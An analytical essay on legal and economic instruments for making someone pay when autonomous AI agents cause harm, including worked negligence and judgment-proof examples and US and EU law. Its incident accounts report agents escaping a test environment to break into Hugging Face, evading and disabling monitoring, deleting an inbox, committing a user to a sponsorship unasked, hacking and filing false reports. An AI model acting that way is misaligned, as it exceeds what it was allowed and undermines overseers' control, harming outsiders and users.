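# Ex ante bonds and ex post liability for harms caused by autonomous agents

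## Agent harms and the four ways to make someone pay

When a business injures an outsider, the law can make someone pay in two broad ways. A court can award damages after the harm (ex post), mainly under strict liability or negligence, or a regulator can forbid the activity until funds are in place to cover possible harm (ex ante), mainly through performance bonds or mandatory insurance. Governments have used both approaches for decades with mines, oil wells, building contractors and cars. The same choice now arises for AI systems that act with little supervision, because some have begun to harm people who had no dealings with the companies behind them.

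### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of the agents and had meant to keep them inside its own research environment. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

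The known damage to Hugging Face was limited. Its first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company later said that five customer datasets were involved. OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), also listed intrusions affecting a customer of the company Modal Labs and a user's account on another, unnamed service.

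Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that on 29 September a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI for an injunction, a court order to stop certain conduct.

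California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which leave open several questions about who is responsible for an agent's acts. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It added that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

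In its suit, the state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could also count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger figure. The penalties would not go to Hugging Face, and the complaint's title does not list damages among the remedies. Four months after the break-in, three parties had made demands on OpenAI, but none had asked a court to award the victims damages.

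### Who could pay

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools or accounts, with little human direction. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) likens a language model to a copilot, which produces text on request, and an agent built on one to an autopilot, which plans and acts. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user sets the goal and leaves almost all the decisions about how to reach it to the agent, which picks the products, writes to the suppliers and spends the money. Any of those steps may harm someone.

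Such an agent has up to three people or companies behind it. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li imagines an agent that works for an insurance claims adjuster, misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. The developer is the company that built the model or the agent, the deployer is the insurance company that put it to work, and the user is the adjuster who gave it the task. Each had a chance to prevent the mistake. The developer could have tested the agent on muddled inboxes, the deployer could have blocked it from sending offers, and the user could have read the draft first.

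In practice, one party often has more than one role. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents that entered Hugging Face, and there was no outside user to share the blame, so that case is simpler than most. In another case, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, who was both user and victim. The developer, Peter Steinberger, was handing the project to a foundation at the time.

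Courts have only begun to decide how to divide liability. Li recounts that in 2024 a California district court let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, and accepted that both Workday and the employer using the software could be directly liable. There are few precedents for agents that cause damage on their own initiative. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the reporter Maggie Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. The underlying difficulty, as Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, is that developer and end user both shape what a model does.

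The agent itself is a fourth candidate to pay, at least in theory. No jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, so a court attributes their acts to an owner. But agents can handle money, and the payments company Stripe has built a framework for financial transactions among them. A deployer could give an agent an account with $10,000 in it, and a law could let victims claim against that account.

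Such a law would give victims something to collect, but it might not deter the agent. Damages change conduct because people and companies expect to lose something they would rather keep. An agent with an empty account has nothing to lose. An agent with $10,000 has that much at stake only if someone has built it to give weight to the balance, and even then a $1 million judgment would take no more from it than a $10,000 judgment. If the deployer must refill the account after each claim, the deployer bears the loss and has a reason to restrict the agent, retrain it or switch it off. If nobody must refill it, the deterrent ends when the account is empty. Kolt doubts more generally that the kinds of incentives, monitoring and enforcement that work on human agents will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. To deter harm, a financial penalty for an agent's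 conduct therefore has to reach a person or firm that can change the conduct.

### The four instruments

A performance bond is money or a guarantee that a party gives in advance and forfeits if it fails in a stated duty or if a stated harm occurs. Such bonds are common in construction. A town that commissions a $5 million school may require the contractor to get a bond by paying a fee to a surety, a company that guarantees the work. If the contractor walks off the site, the surety pays to have the school finished, up to the limit of the bond, and then reclaims the money from the contractor. The deployer of an agent might similarly deposit $1 million before the agent runs and forfeit some or all of it if the agent enters a stranger's computers.

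Mandatory insurance is a rule that anyone carrying on an activity must have liability cover of a stated amount, as drivers must in many countries. If a driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the insurer pays the cyclist up to the policy limit, even if the driver has no savings. Unlike a surety, the insurer does not normally recover the money from the driver. It spreads the loss over many drivers' premiums, though this driver's premium may well go up the next year.

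Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts in the United States have long applied this rule to blasting. Suppose a crew dynamites rock for a new road, follows every precaution, and still cracks the foundation of a nearby house. The homeowner must show that the blast caused the crack and how much the repair costs, but does not have to show that the crew made a mistake.

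Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. A driver who hits a parked car while reading a text message owes the owner for the repair, but may owe nothing if he was paying attention at a sensible speed and a sound tyre burst without warning. When an agent causes harm, liability therefore depends on what the company did beforehand, such as how it tested the agent, what access it allowed and whether anybody was watching. Much of California's complaint argues along these lines, alleging ignored warnings and missing oversight, although the state has not pleaded negligence.

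These four methods are only partly alternatives to one another. Strict liability and negligence determine who owes money to whom. Liability insurance pays a debt that one of those rules has created, so if the driver owes the cyclist nothing, the driver's liability insurer owes nothing either. A bond is more flexible because its terms can specify the event that triggers payment, so payment need not wait for a court to find fault. A government may therefore combine an ex ante instrument with an ex post one, as most do for cars. The Trump administration has so far favored ex post liability for AI. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules.

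### Deterring, compensating and screening

People who favour different instruments often have different aims. One aim is to deter harm by making whoever controls a risk bear its cost. Another is to compensate victims. The third is to screen out operators who are reckless, incompetent or unable to pay for the damage they may do.

A payment can deter harm or compensate victims without doing both. The civil penalties in California's suit might deter OpenAI and its competitors, but they would not compensate the people whose data the agents accessed. Insurance sold at the same price to every firm would compensate victims but do little to deter carelessness, since careless firms would pay no more than careful ones.

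Screening mostly needs an instrument that operates in advance. A surety that expects to lose money on a contractor refuses the bond or raises the fee, and a contractor who cannot find a surety does not get the job. However, a surety may also turn away a careful newcomer that has no record. Courts can exclude an operator only after an alleged harm. In September 2026, for example, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

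### Care, activity, expected loss and moral hazard

An invented example will illustrate the terms used in these comparisons. A firm runs an agent that tidies databases overnight. In one job out of 1,000, the agent destroys someone else's records, which cost their owner $50,000 to rebuild.

The expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Here it is 1/1,000 times $50,000, or $50 a job. This is an average, since most jobs do no damage and a few do a great deal. A one-in-10-million chance of a $500 million harm also has an expected loss of $50, but a small firm could pay for a $50,000 accident and not for a $500 million one.

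Nobody knows the probability of harm well for real agents. Li observes that insurers have difficulty setting a price because agents leave a thin audit trail and behave inconsistently. The public record also appears incomplete. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the 80-odd losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. Even a full count of incidents would not give a probability without the number of test runs that went as planned.

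The care level is how carefully someone does something. Suppose the firm can have a person review the agent's plan before each job for $10, which cuts the chance of an accident to one in 5,000 and the expected loss from $50 to $10. Spending $10 to avoid $40 of expected harm is worthwhile for society, but the firm has a financial reason to do it only if it would otherwise pay more than $10 of that $40.

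The activity level is how much of an activity someone does. With the review in place, the expected annual loss is $10,000 for 1,000 jobs and $200,000 for 20,000, though the firm takes equal care in each job. Some of those jobs may not be worth doing. A job that earns the firm $15 leaves $5 after the review, which is less than the $10 of harm it is expected to cause. Activity matters a lot for software because copies cost little to make. According to Li, Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, registered 770,000 agents within days of its launch in January 2026 and had more than 2.8 million by early March.

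Moral hazard is the fall in care that follows when someone else bears the loss. Suppose the firm buys insurance that covers every claim in full, at a premium that doesn't depend on whether anyone reviews the jobs. Dropping the review saves the firm $10 a job, but the expected loss rises from $10 to $50, and the insurer bears the extra $40. One common remedy is a deductible, the first part of each claim, which the insured firm must pay. With a deductible of $15,000, the review saves the firm an average of $12 a job in deductibles, slightly more than the $10 it costs, so the firm has a reason to bring the reviewer back.

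## Strict liability and negligence for what agents do

### The cost of care

The firm that runs the database agent has to decide how careful to be, and the law influences that decision through the bill the firm expects after an accident. Assume for now that the firm can pay whatever a court awards, since limited assets change the analysis. Economists describe the firm's position with three quantities. The cost of care, x, is what the firm spends on precautions for each job. The accident probability, p(x), falls as x rises. The harm, h, is the victim's loss if an accident happens. The total cost of a job is then

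x + p(x)h

or the cost of the precautions plus the expected loss. The economist Steven Shavell used a model of this kind to compare strict liability and negligence in 1980, and much of the later literature starts from it.

The best level of care for society minimizes this sum. The first precautions usually prevent a lot of harm and later ones less, so the firm should keep spending until the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The best level x* therefore satisfies −p′(x*)h = 1. Real precautions come in discrete steps. In the database example, the firm can use zero, one or two reviewers, and the harm is $50,000 in each case.

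| Care on each job | Cost of care | Accident probability | Expected harm | Total cost | Firm's cost under strict liability | Firm's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | $0 | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| One reviewer | $10 | 1 in 5,000 | $10 | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| Two reviewers | $25 | 1 in 10,000 | $5 | $30 | $30 | $25 |

One reviewer is best. The second costs another $15 and prevents only $5 of expected harm.

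Under strict liability, the firm pays for its precautions and for every accident, so it bears the total cost and hires one reviewer. No judge has to know that one is the right number. Under negligence, the court must first decide how much care the law requires. If it requires one reviewer, a firm that has one pays $10 a job and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, while a firm with none pays for all its accidents, so the firm again hires one reviewer.

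### How many agents to run

The two rules differ in who bears the $10 of expected harm that remains after the review. Suppose the firm could run up to five agents, each doing 1,000 jobs a year. There is enough work worth $40 a job for three of them. The fourth and fifth would do minor jobs worth $15 each.

Under strict liability, a job costs the firm $20 on average, so it runs three agents and makes $60,000 a year. Under negligence, a job costs it $10, so it runs all five and makes $100,000. The two extra agents add $10,000 to the firm's earnings under negligence but cause $20,000 of expected harm to strangers. A court applying negligence would not find the firm at fault, because it took proper care in every job.

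In principle, a court could hold that running an additional agent was itself negligent. In practice, courts examine how a defendant did something and seldom how often, because they would need to know what each additional job was worth. Wages used to limit this problem, since a firm that had to pay a person $20 to tidy a database would not have done so when the job was worth only $15. A copy of an agent costs far less, so liability may be the only substantial cost that stops a firm from running more of them.

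### What a claimant must prove

Suppose the agent deletes the customer records of a wholesaler that has no contract with the firm. In a negligence claim, the wholesaler must show that the firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm fell below the required standard, that harm of this kind was foreseeable, and that the failure caused the loss.

Duty is often the easiest of these. Under California's general rule, as the state Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it in an analysis of AI legislation, everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. Purely financial losses are an important exception. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas storage site in Los Angeles recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not damaged their property. A court might treat deleted records as either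 damaged property or a financial loss, and the wholesaler's claim could depend on which it chooses.

American courts often determine the standard of care with a test that Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. In the invented example, skipping the review is negligent because a $10 review would have prevented an expected loss of $40. A real court would have to estimate how often the agent errs with and without a reviewer, which even the firm may not know.

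Foreseeability is harder to settle because nobody can predict the route an agent will take. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that if neither the developer nor the user could foresee how the harm came about, the requirement risks becoming a fiction that courts apply after the event. One answer, which Yao credits to the legal scholar Anat Lior, is to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Anyone could predict that an agent with permission to delete records will sometimes delete the wrong ones, even if nobody could predict which records or when. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but says it does not show how to divide the fault among several parties. This broader test also gets easier to satisfy with each incident. After more than 80 losses of control during testing, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the next one was unforeseeable.

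Causation creates a less obvious problem. The wholesaler must usually show that proper care by the firm would more likely than not have avoided the accident. One reviewer prevents four accidents in five, so a claimant can meet that test if the firm left the reviewer out. A weaker precaution might be a $5 automatic check that lowers the accident rate from one in 1,000 to one in 1,500. The check is worth having because it prevents about $17 of expected harm per job, but it would stop only one accident in three. Each victim of a firm that skipped it would therefore fail to prove causation, and the firm would save $5 a job without risking liability.

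Courts have met this difficulty in medicine, where a doctor's mistake may have deprived a patient of a one-in-three chance of recovery. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, draws the same parallel and argues that the law already has solutions that can be extended to AI. Some American courts award damages in proportion to the lost chance. Under that rule, the wholesaler would recover a third of its $50,000. The firm would then expect to pay about $17 a job if it left out the check, so it would spend the $5 on it.

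The claimant must also choose whom to sue. Yao discusses an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. In a lawsuit, Heyneman could blame whoever built or supplied the agent for letting it commit him to a five-figure sum without asking him first, and they could blame him for giving it a broad instruction and going to bed. An outsider who had lost money would not know beforehand which of them a court would believe.

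### Precautions that courts cannot see

Strict liability spares the claimant the argument about care. That matters most for AI developers, whose precautions mostly happen in private.

A judge can easily identify some lapses once they come out, such as a safeguard that someone switched off. In its suit over the Hugging Face break-in, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) alleges that OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the automatic filters that should block dangerous cyber activity, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). It is much harder to say whether a developer should have tested a model for another month, trained it differently or assigned more people to watch the logs. There is no settled professional practice for these choices, and the people best able to judge them mostly work for the defendant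 or its competitors.

Even a state with subpoena powers can have trouble getting the evidence. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI disputes this, and a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The wholesaler has no subpoena power before it files a lawsuit, and $50,000 would not pay for many days of expert testimony.

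A firm may skip a precaution under negligence that it would take under strict liability. Suppose half of all victims find out whose agent harmed them, and a third of those can prove there was no reviewer. Under negligence, a firm that skips the review then pays for one accident in six. Its expected liability is about $8 a job, less than the $10 review, so it drops the reviewer. Under strict liability, the firm pays for half of all accidents whether or not it uses a reviewer. Its expected cost is $25 a job without the reviewer and $15 with one, including the reviewer's fee, so it keeps the reviewer.

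Uncertainty can also lead developers to take too much care. A developer that does not know whether a court will require one reviewer or two may hire two to be safe, which is wasteful in this example. Developers with a reputation to protect are the most likely to do this, while a careless developer may reasonably bet that its carelessness won't be discovered.

### Harms, injurers and lost benefits

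The first difficulty with strict liability is deciding which harms to count. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists acts by agents, including making a false report to the Philadelphia police, trying to hack a university's digital library and getting past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The police may have wasted some hours on the false report, and the paywall's owner lost a fee. A rule that the injurer pays for all harm needs a way to price such harms or exclude them. Blasting cases offer little help because the damage in them, such as a cracked foundation, can be priced at the cost of repair.

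Incentives to take care also depend on which company is liable. If only the developer is strictly liable, the deployer has no financial reason to pay for a reviewer unless its contract with the developer requires one. If only the deployer is liable, the developer has less reason to train a safer model, though deployers who can tell safe agents from dangerous ones will pay more for the safe ones. Making both liable to the victim, and dividing the damages between them according to fault, gives each a reason to take care. It also revives the dispute about care that strict liability was meant to avoid, but the dispute is between the two companies, and the victim does not have to wait for them to resolve it.

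Victims can often take precautions as well. A wholesaler that knows it will be fully compensated for lost records has little reason to back them up. Most strict liability regimes allow some reduction in damages when the victim was careless, but judges must then assess the victim's conduct.

The objection that carries most weight with governments is that strict liability discourages useful activity. In the database example, it stops the $15 jobs, which is right if they benefit only the firm. But if each job also saves other people $10, for instance because clean records help them find a lost order, the firm will refuse a job that would leave society $5 better off. Herbosch calls such spillovers "benefit externalization" and treats them as one of the few features that really set AI apart for liability purposes. They are greatest for free software. The developer of OpenClaw, the open-source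 agent, gave it away, and a developer who earns nothing from each copy could not cover even a small expected loss on it. In theory, a subsidy could solve this without changing liability, but lawmakers would have to identify the activities with real spillovers and direct the money to them.

### Whether tort law needs a new rule for agents

Herbosch criticises other scholars for assuming that AI is uniquely disruptive, and proposes only small changes to liability law. American product liability law distinguishes design defects, where courts usually weigh the design's risks and benefits, from manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design and the maker is liable however careful it was. One of Herbosch's changes would class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that a claimant harmed by a badly trained agent could win without proving that the developer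 was careless.

That proposal would help a customer whose purchased agent goes wrong, but it does much less for Hugging Face, which was attacked by experimental models that OpenAI was testing and had not sold. Herbosch also limits his analysis to existing and foreseeable systems that perform specific, targeted tasks. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack over two and a half days fit that description poorly, so his comparison with ordinary products looks weaker in late 2026 than when he made it.

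Kolt starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, and from the economics of delegation. Both fields have long dealt with assistants who know things their employers don't, exceed their authority, serve their own interests or pass work to others. A user's agent that hires other agents raises the old question of whether an assistant may delegate. This approach could help outsiders who are harmed, because an employer must pay for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. But the legal definition of agency requires two persons who agree that one will act for the other, and software cannot agree to anything. An employer's liability also normally depends on the employee having done wrong, so courts would have to decide what counts as carelessness by a program. Kolt argues that new technical and legal infrastructure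 is also needed, including ways to make agents' activity visible. Agency law may be more useful for showing what that infrastructure must do than for deciding who pays.

Yao would have courts examine the record of interactions between the human and the agent. If a person directs the software step by step, courts would treat it as a tool and apply the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings. If the two plan together, as in the Davos case, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors and professional advice. If the agent changes its own aims without checking with anyone, which Yao calls autonomous drift, courts would draw on strict product liability and the rules on employees who leave their assigned task for business of their own. An employer is generally liable for a delivery driver who stops for lunch on the way, but not for one who takes the van on holiday. By analogy,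 the further an agent strays from what the user authorised, the stronger the case for holding the developer liable.

In one of Yao's four cases, from February 2026, a software maintainer rejected a code contribution from an agent, which then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The operator had told the agent to find bugs and write blog posts, but had not read this post before it was published. Yao classes the first stage, when the operator assigned the work, as joint planning. Much then depends on the point in the log at which the agent departed from its assignment.

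This makes the log the most important piece of evidence, but the defendant usually holds it, and it may be incomplete. According to Boone, California's complaint notes that OpenAI reported having internally deployed agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard partly addresses this problem because it includes a duty to keep logs fit for an investigation, so a developer without a usable log would have breached its duty. The framework fits less well where no user gave the agent an assignment, and for victims such as Hugging Face, who never interacted with the agent except as its target.

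Gabriel Weil makes the broadest case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should treat training and deploying certain advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting. His reasoning is close to the activity-level argument. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow every known precaution and still impose a serious risk on the public. Under negligence law, a court would consider whether the developer skipped an available safeguard, but probably not whether it should have built or released the system at all, given what was known. Strict liability makes the developer consider that question itself. Weil also proposes using punitive damages to address harms too large for anyone to compensate.

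Courts could adopt Weil's rule without new legislation, but they would have to stretch the existing test. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not a matter of common usage. The argument is stronger for developers than for deployers, because only a few companies train the most advanced models, while using AI agents is becoming quite common. The requirement of physical harm is a bigger obstacle. It would exclude the theft of data from Hugging Face and probably the wholesaler's lost records, along with most of the harm that agents are known to have done so far. Weil's rule is therefore best suited to the disasters that mainly worry him, and negligence or product liability would still have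 to cover everyday accidents.

### American law at the end of 2026

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so federal officials who say that existing liability is enough are relying largely on state courts. Eastland reports that President Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, his new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough to support federal action. A House Democrat has circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

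Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". Under the text given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they keep every other defence, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. The law therefore does not create strict liability, and claimants still face nearly all the proof problems described above.

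LASST relies on AB 316 in its suit against OpenAI. Its main allegation is that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law, which applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a computer system, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Knowledge is difficult to prove because OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. AB 316 prevents the company from blaming its agents, but LASST must still prove knowledge. It would have to persuade the court that the agents' actions count as OpenAI's own, or that OpenAI acted knowingly enough by running the tests as it did. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST's standing is also in question because Hugging Face is not a party. Constantin reports that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack.

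The attorney general does not have that difficulty, but his two legal theories raise others. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the nuisance provisions protect rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people, as Xinhua explains. A court will have to decide whether an internal experiment is a business practice, and whether an attack with only a few known victims interfered with a public right. The claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards is more conventional. If the state wins only on that claim, the judgment will do little to settle who pays when an agent causes damage but its company misled no one.

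A Florida case may test the more familiar rules first. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists two negligence claims and two product liability claims among the complaint's ten. The product liability claims depend partly on whether a court regards ChatGPT as a product, since American courts have often treated software as a service and applied negligence instead. A ruling that it is a product would also matter for agents, because many run on the same models and reach customers in the same way.

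### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's revised product liability directive expressly defines software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity. The EU has had common product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after that date.

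Liability under the directive does not depend on fault, but the claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which leaves some room for argument about agents. A buyer might reasonably expect an agent never to delete a stranger's files, or might expect the error rate stated in the manual, of one mistake in 5,000 jobs. To help claimants with proof, the directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

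The directive's main limit is the kinds of loss it covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It also mentions that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of private data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes and does not compensate businesses, so neither the wholesaler nor Hugging Face could claim under it.

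In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to bring fault-based claims under national law. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

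The agent incidents of 2026 have reopened the argument. Interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. The debate now extends to harm that a system causes during testing, before it is on the market. The centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about bringing liability rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Until they settle the matter, a European business whose records an agent destroys must rely on national law, which in most cases still means proving that somebody was careless.

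## When the responsible party cannot pay

A business that proves its case may still collect very little. If an agent does $10 million of damage and its operator owns $2 million, the victims can recover at most $2 million, whichever liability rule the court applies. Lawyers call an operator judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. The shortfall also affects how careful the operator is beforehand, because the operator can lose no more than it owns.

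### Care with limited assets

The standard model of this problem comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. It keeps the cost of care x, the accident probability p(x) and the harm h, and adds the injurer's assets, y, which are smaller than h. An injurer with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. Under strict liability, an injurer who cares only about average outcomes therefore minimises

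x + p(x)y

while the cost to society is still x + p(x)h. Preventing an accident saves society h but saves the injurer only y, so the injurer stops spending on precautions too early. Shavell proves that care rises with assets, and that an injurer with very few assets takes no care at all.

The injurer also does too much of the activity, because it goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds x + p(x)y, even if the benefit is less than x + p(x)h. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. If the company had to count all of those losses, it might build a coal plant instead.

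### A $10 million example

Suppose an operator runs an agent that would cause $10 million of harm in an accident. The chance of an accident is 2% a year, but the operator can cut it to 1% by paying people $60,000 a year to watch the agent. Monitoring is efficient because it lowers the total expected cost from $200,000 a year to $160,000, which is $60,000 for monitoring plus $100,000 of expected harm.

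Under strict liability, an operator with assets of y expects to lose 0.02y a year without monitoring and $60,000 + 0.01y with it. It pays for monitoring only if 0.01y is more than $60,000, which requires assets above $6 million. Under negligence, an operator that monitors its agent owes no damages, so it compares 0.02y with the $60,000 cost of monitoring and pays for monitoring if its assets exceed $3 million.

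| Operator's assets | Strict liability: cost without monitoring | Strict liability: cost with monitoring | Negligence: cost without monitoring | Negligence: cost with monitoring | Who monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $40,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | Nobody |
| $4 million | $80,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 | Only operators under negligence |
| $8 million | $160,000 | $140,000 | $160,000 | $60,000 | Operators under either rule |
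| $10 million | $200,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 | Operators under either rule |

Negligence induces care at lower asset levels than strict liability does, because taking care saves the operator more. Under strict liability, monitoring halves the chance that an operator with $4 million will lose everything, which saves it an average of $40,000 a year. Under negligence, an operator that monitors is not liable at all, so monitoring saves it an average of $80,000 a year. Shavell shows that, in general, injurers under negligence start to take efficient care at an asset level below the size of the harm, where strict liability would still produce too little care.

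Negligence's advantage over strict liability depends on courts finding out who was careless. The negligence threshold in the table holds only if victims can always prove that nobody was watching the agent. If they could prove it only half the time, an operator without monitoring would expect to lose 1% of its assets a year, and the threshold would rise to $6 million, the same as under strict liability. If they could prove it a third of the time, the threshold would be $9 million. AI developers take most of their precautions in private, so the higher figures may be more accurate for them.

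The liability rule that prevents more accidents can leave the remaining victims with less compensation. Under negligence, the operator with $4 million monitors its agent, so it owes nothing to the victims of the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, the same operator does not monitor its agent and has twice as many accidents, but the victims of each accident share $4 million.

Under strict liability, an operator with $2 million in assets faces an expected liability of $40,000 a year. If the work brings in $50,000 a year, the operator will run the agent and be $10,000 better off. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, so society will be $150,000 worse off.

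### Why poorer firms decline insurance

Insurance could in principle restore the missing incentive, because it replaces a rare loss with a regular premium. But the operators who most need cover have the least reason to buy it. Without monitoring, a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout on $10 million of cover is $200,000 a year. The operator with $2 million expects to lose only $40,000 a year without insurance, so four-fifths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

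A smaller policy would not help this operator either. After a $10 million accident, the victims are entitled to both the insurance money and the operator's own $2 million, so the first $8 million of cover goes to them without protecting any of the operator's money.

In Shavell's model, an injurer that cares only about average outcomes never buys insurance if its assets are less than the harm. One that dislikes risk buys full cover if its assets are above a critical level and none if they are below it. This level is higher when insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, because they then offer only partial cover, which is worth less. Under negligence, neither kind of injurer buys insurance, because a careful injurer has no liability to insure and a careless one with few assets would be paying mainly for other people's losses. Shavell adds that injurers that dislike risk might still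 buy cover if they feared that a court would wrongly find them careless.

In practice, firms do buy some cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that general liability and cyber policies are practically a condition of selling AI to large business customers. Accidents also vary in size, which Shavell's basic model leaves out. An operator with $2 million would have to pay a $100,000 claim itself, so it may well insure against claims like that. It still has little reason to insure against the $10 million disaster, which is the main economic argument for making cover compulsory.

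### When care uses up the assets

These calculations assume that care does not use up assets, so an operator that spends $60,000 on monitoring has as much left to lose as one that spends nothing. Shavell treats care as effort with a money value, mainly to keep the mathematics simple. If the $60,000 comes out of the assets that victims could claim, a careful operator can lose only y − $60,000 in an accident. The threshold under strict liability then falls from $6 million to $5.94 million, and the negligence threshold stays at $3 million.

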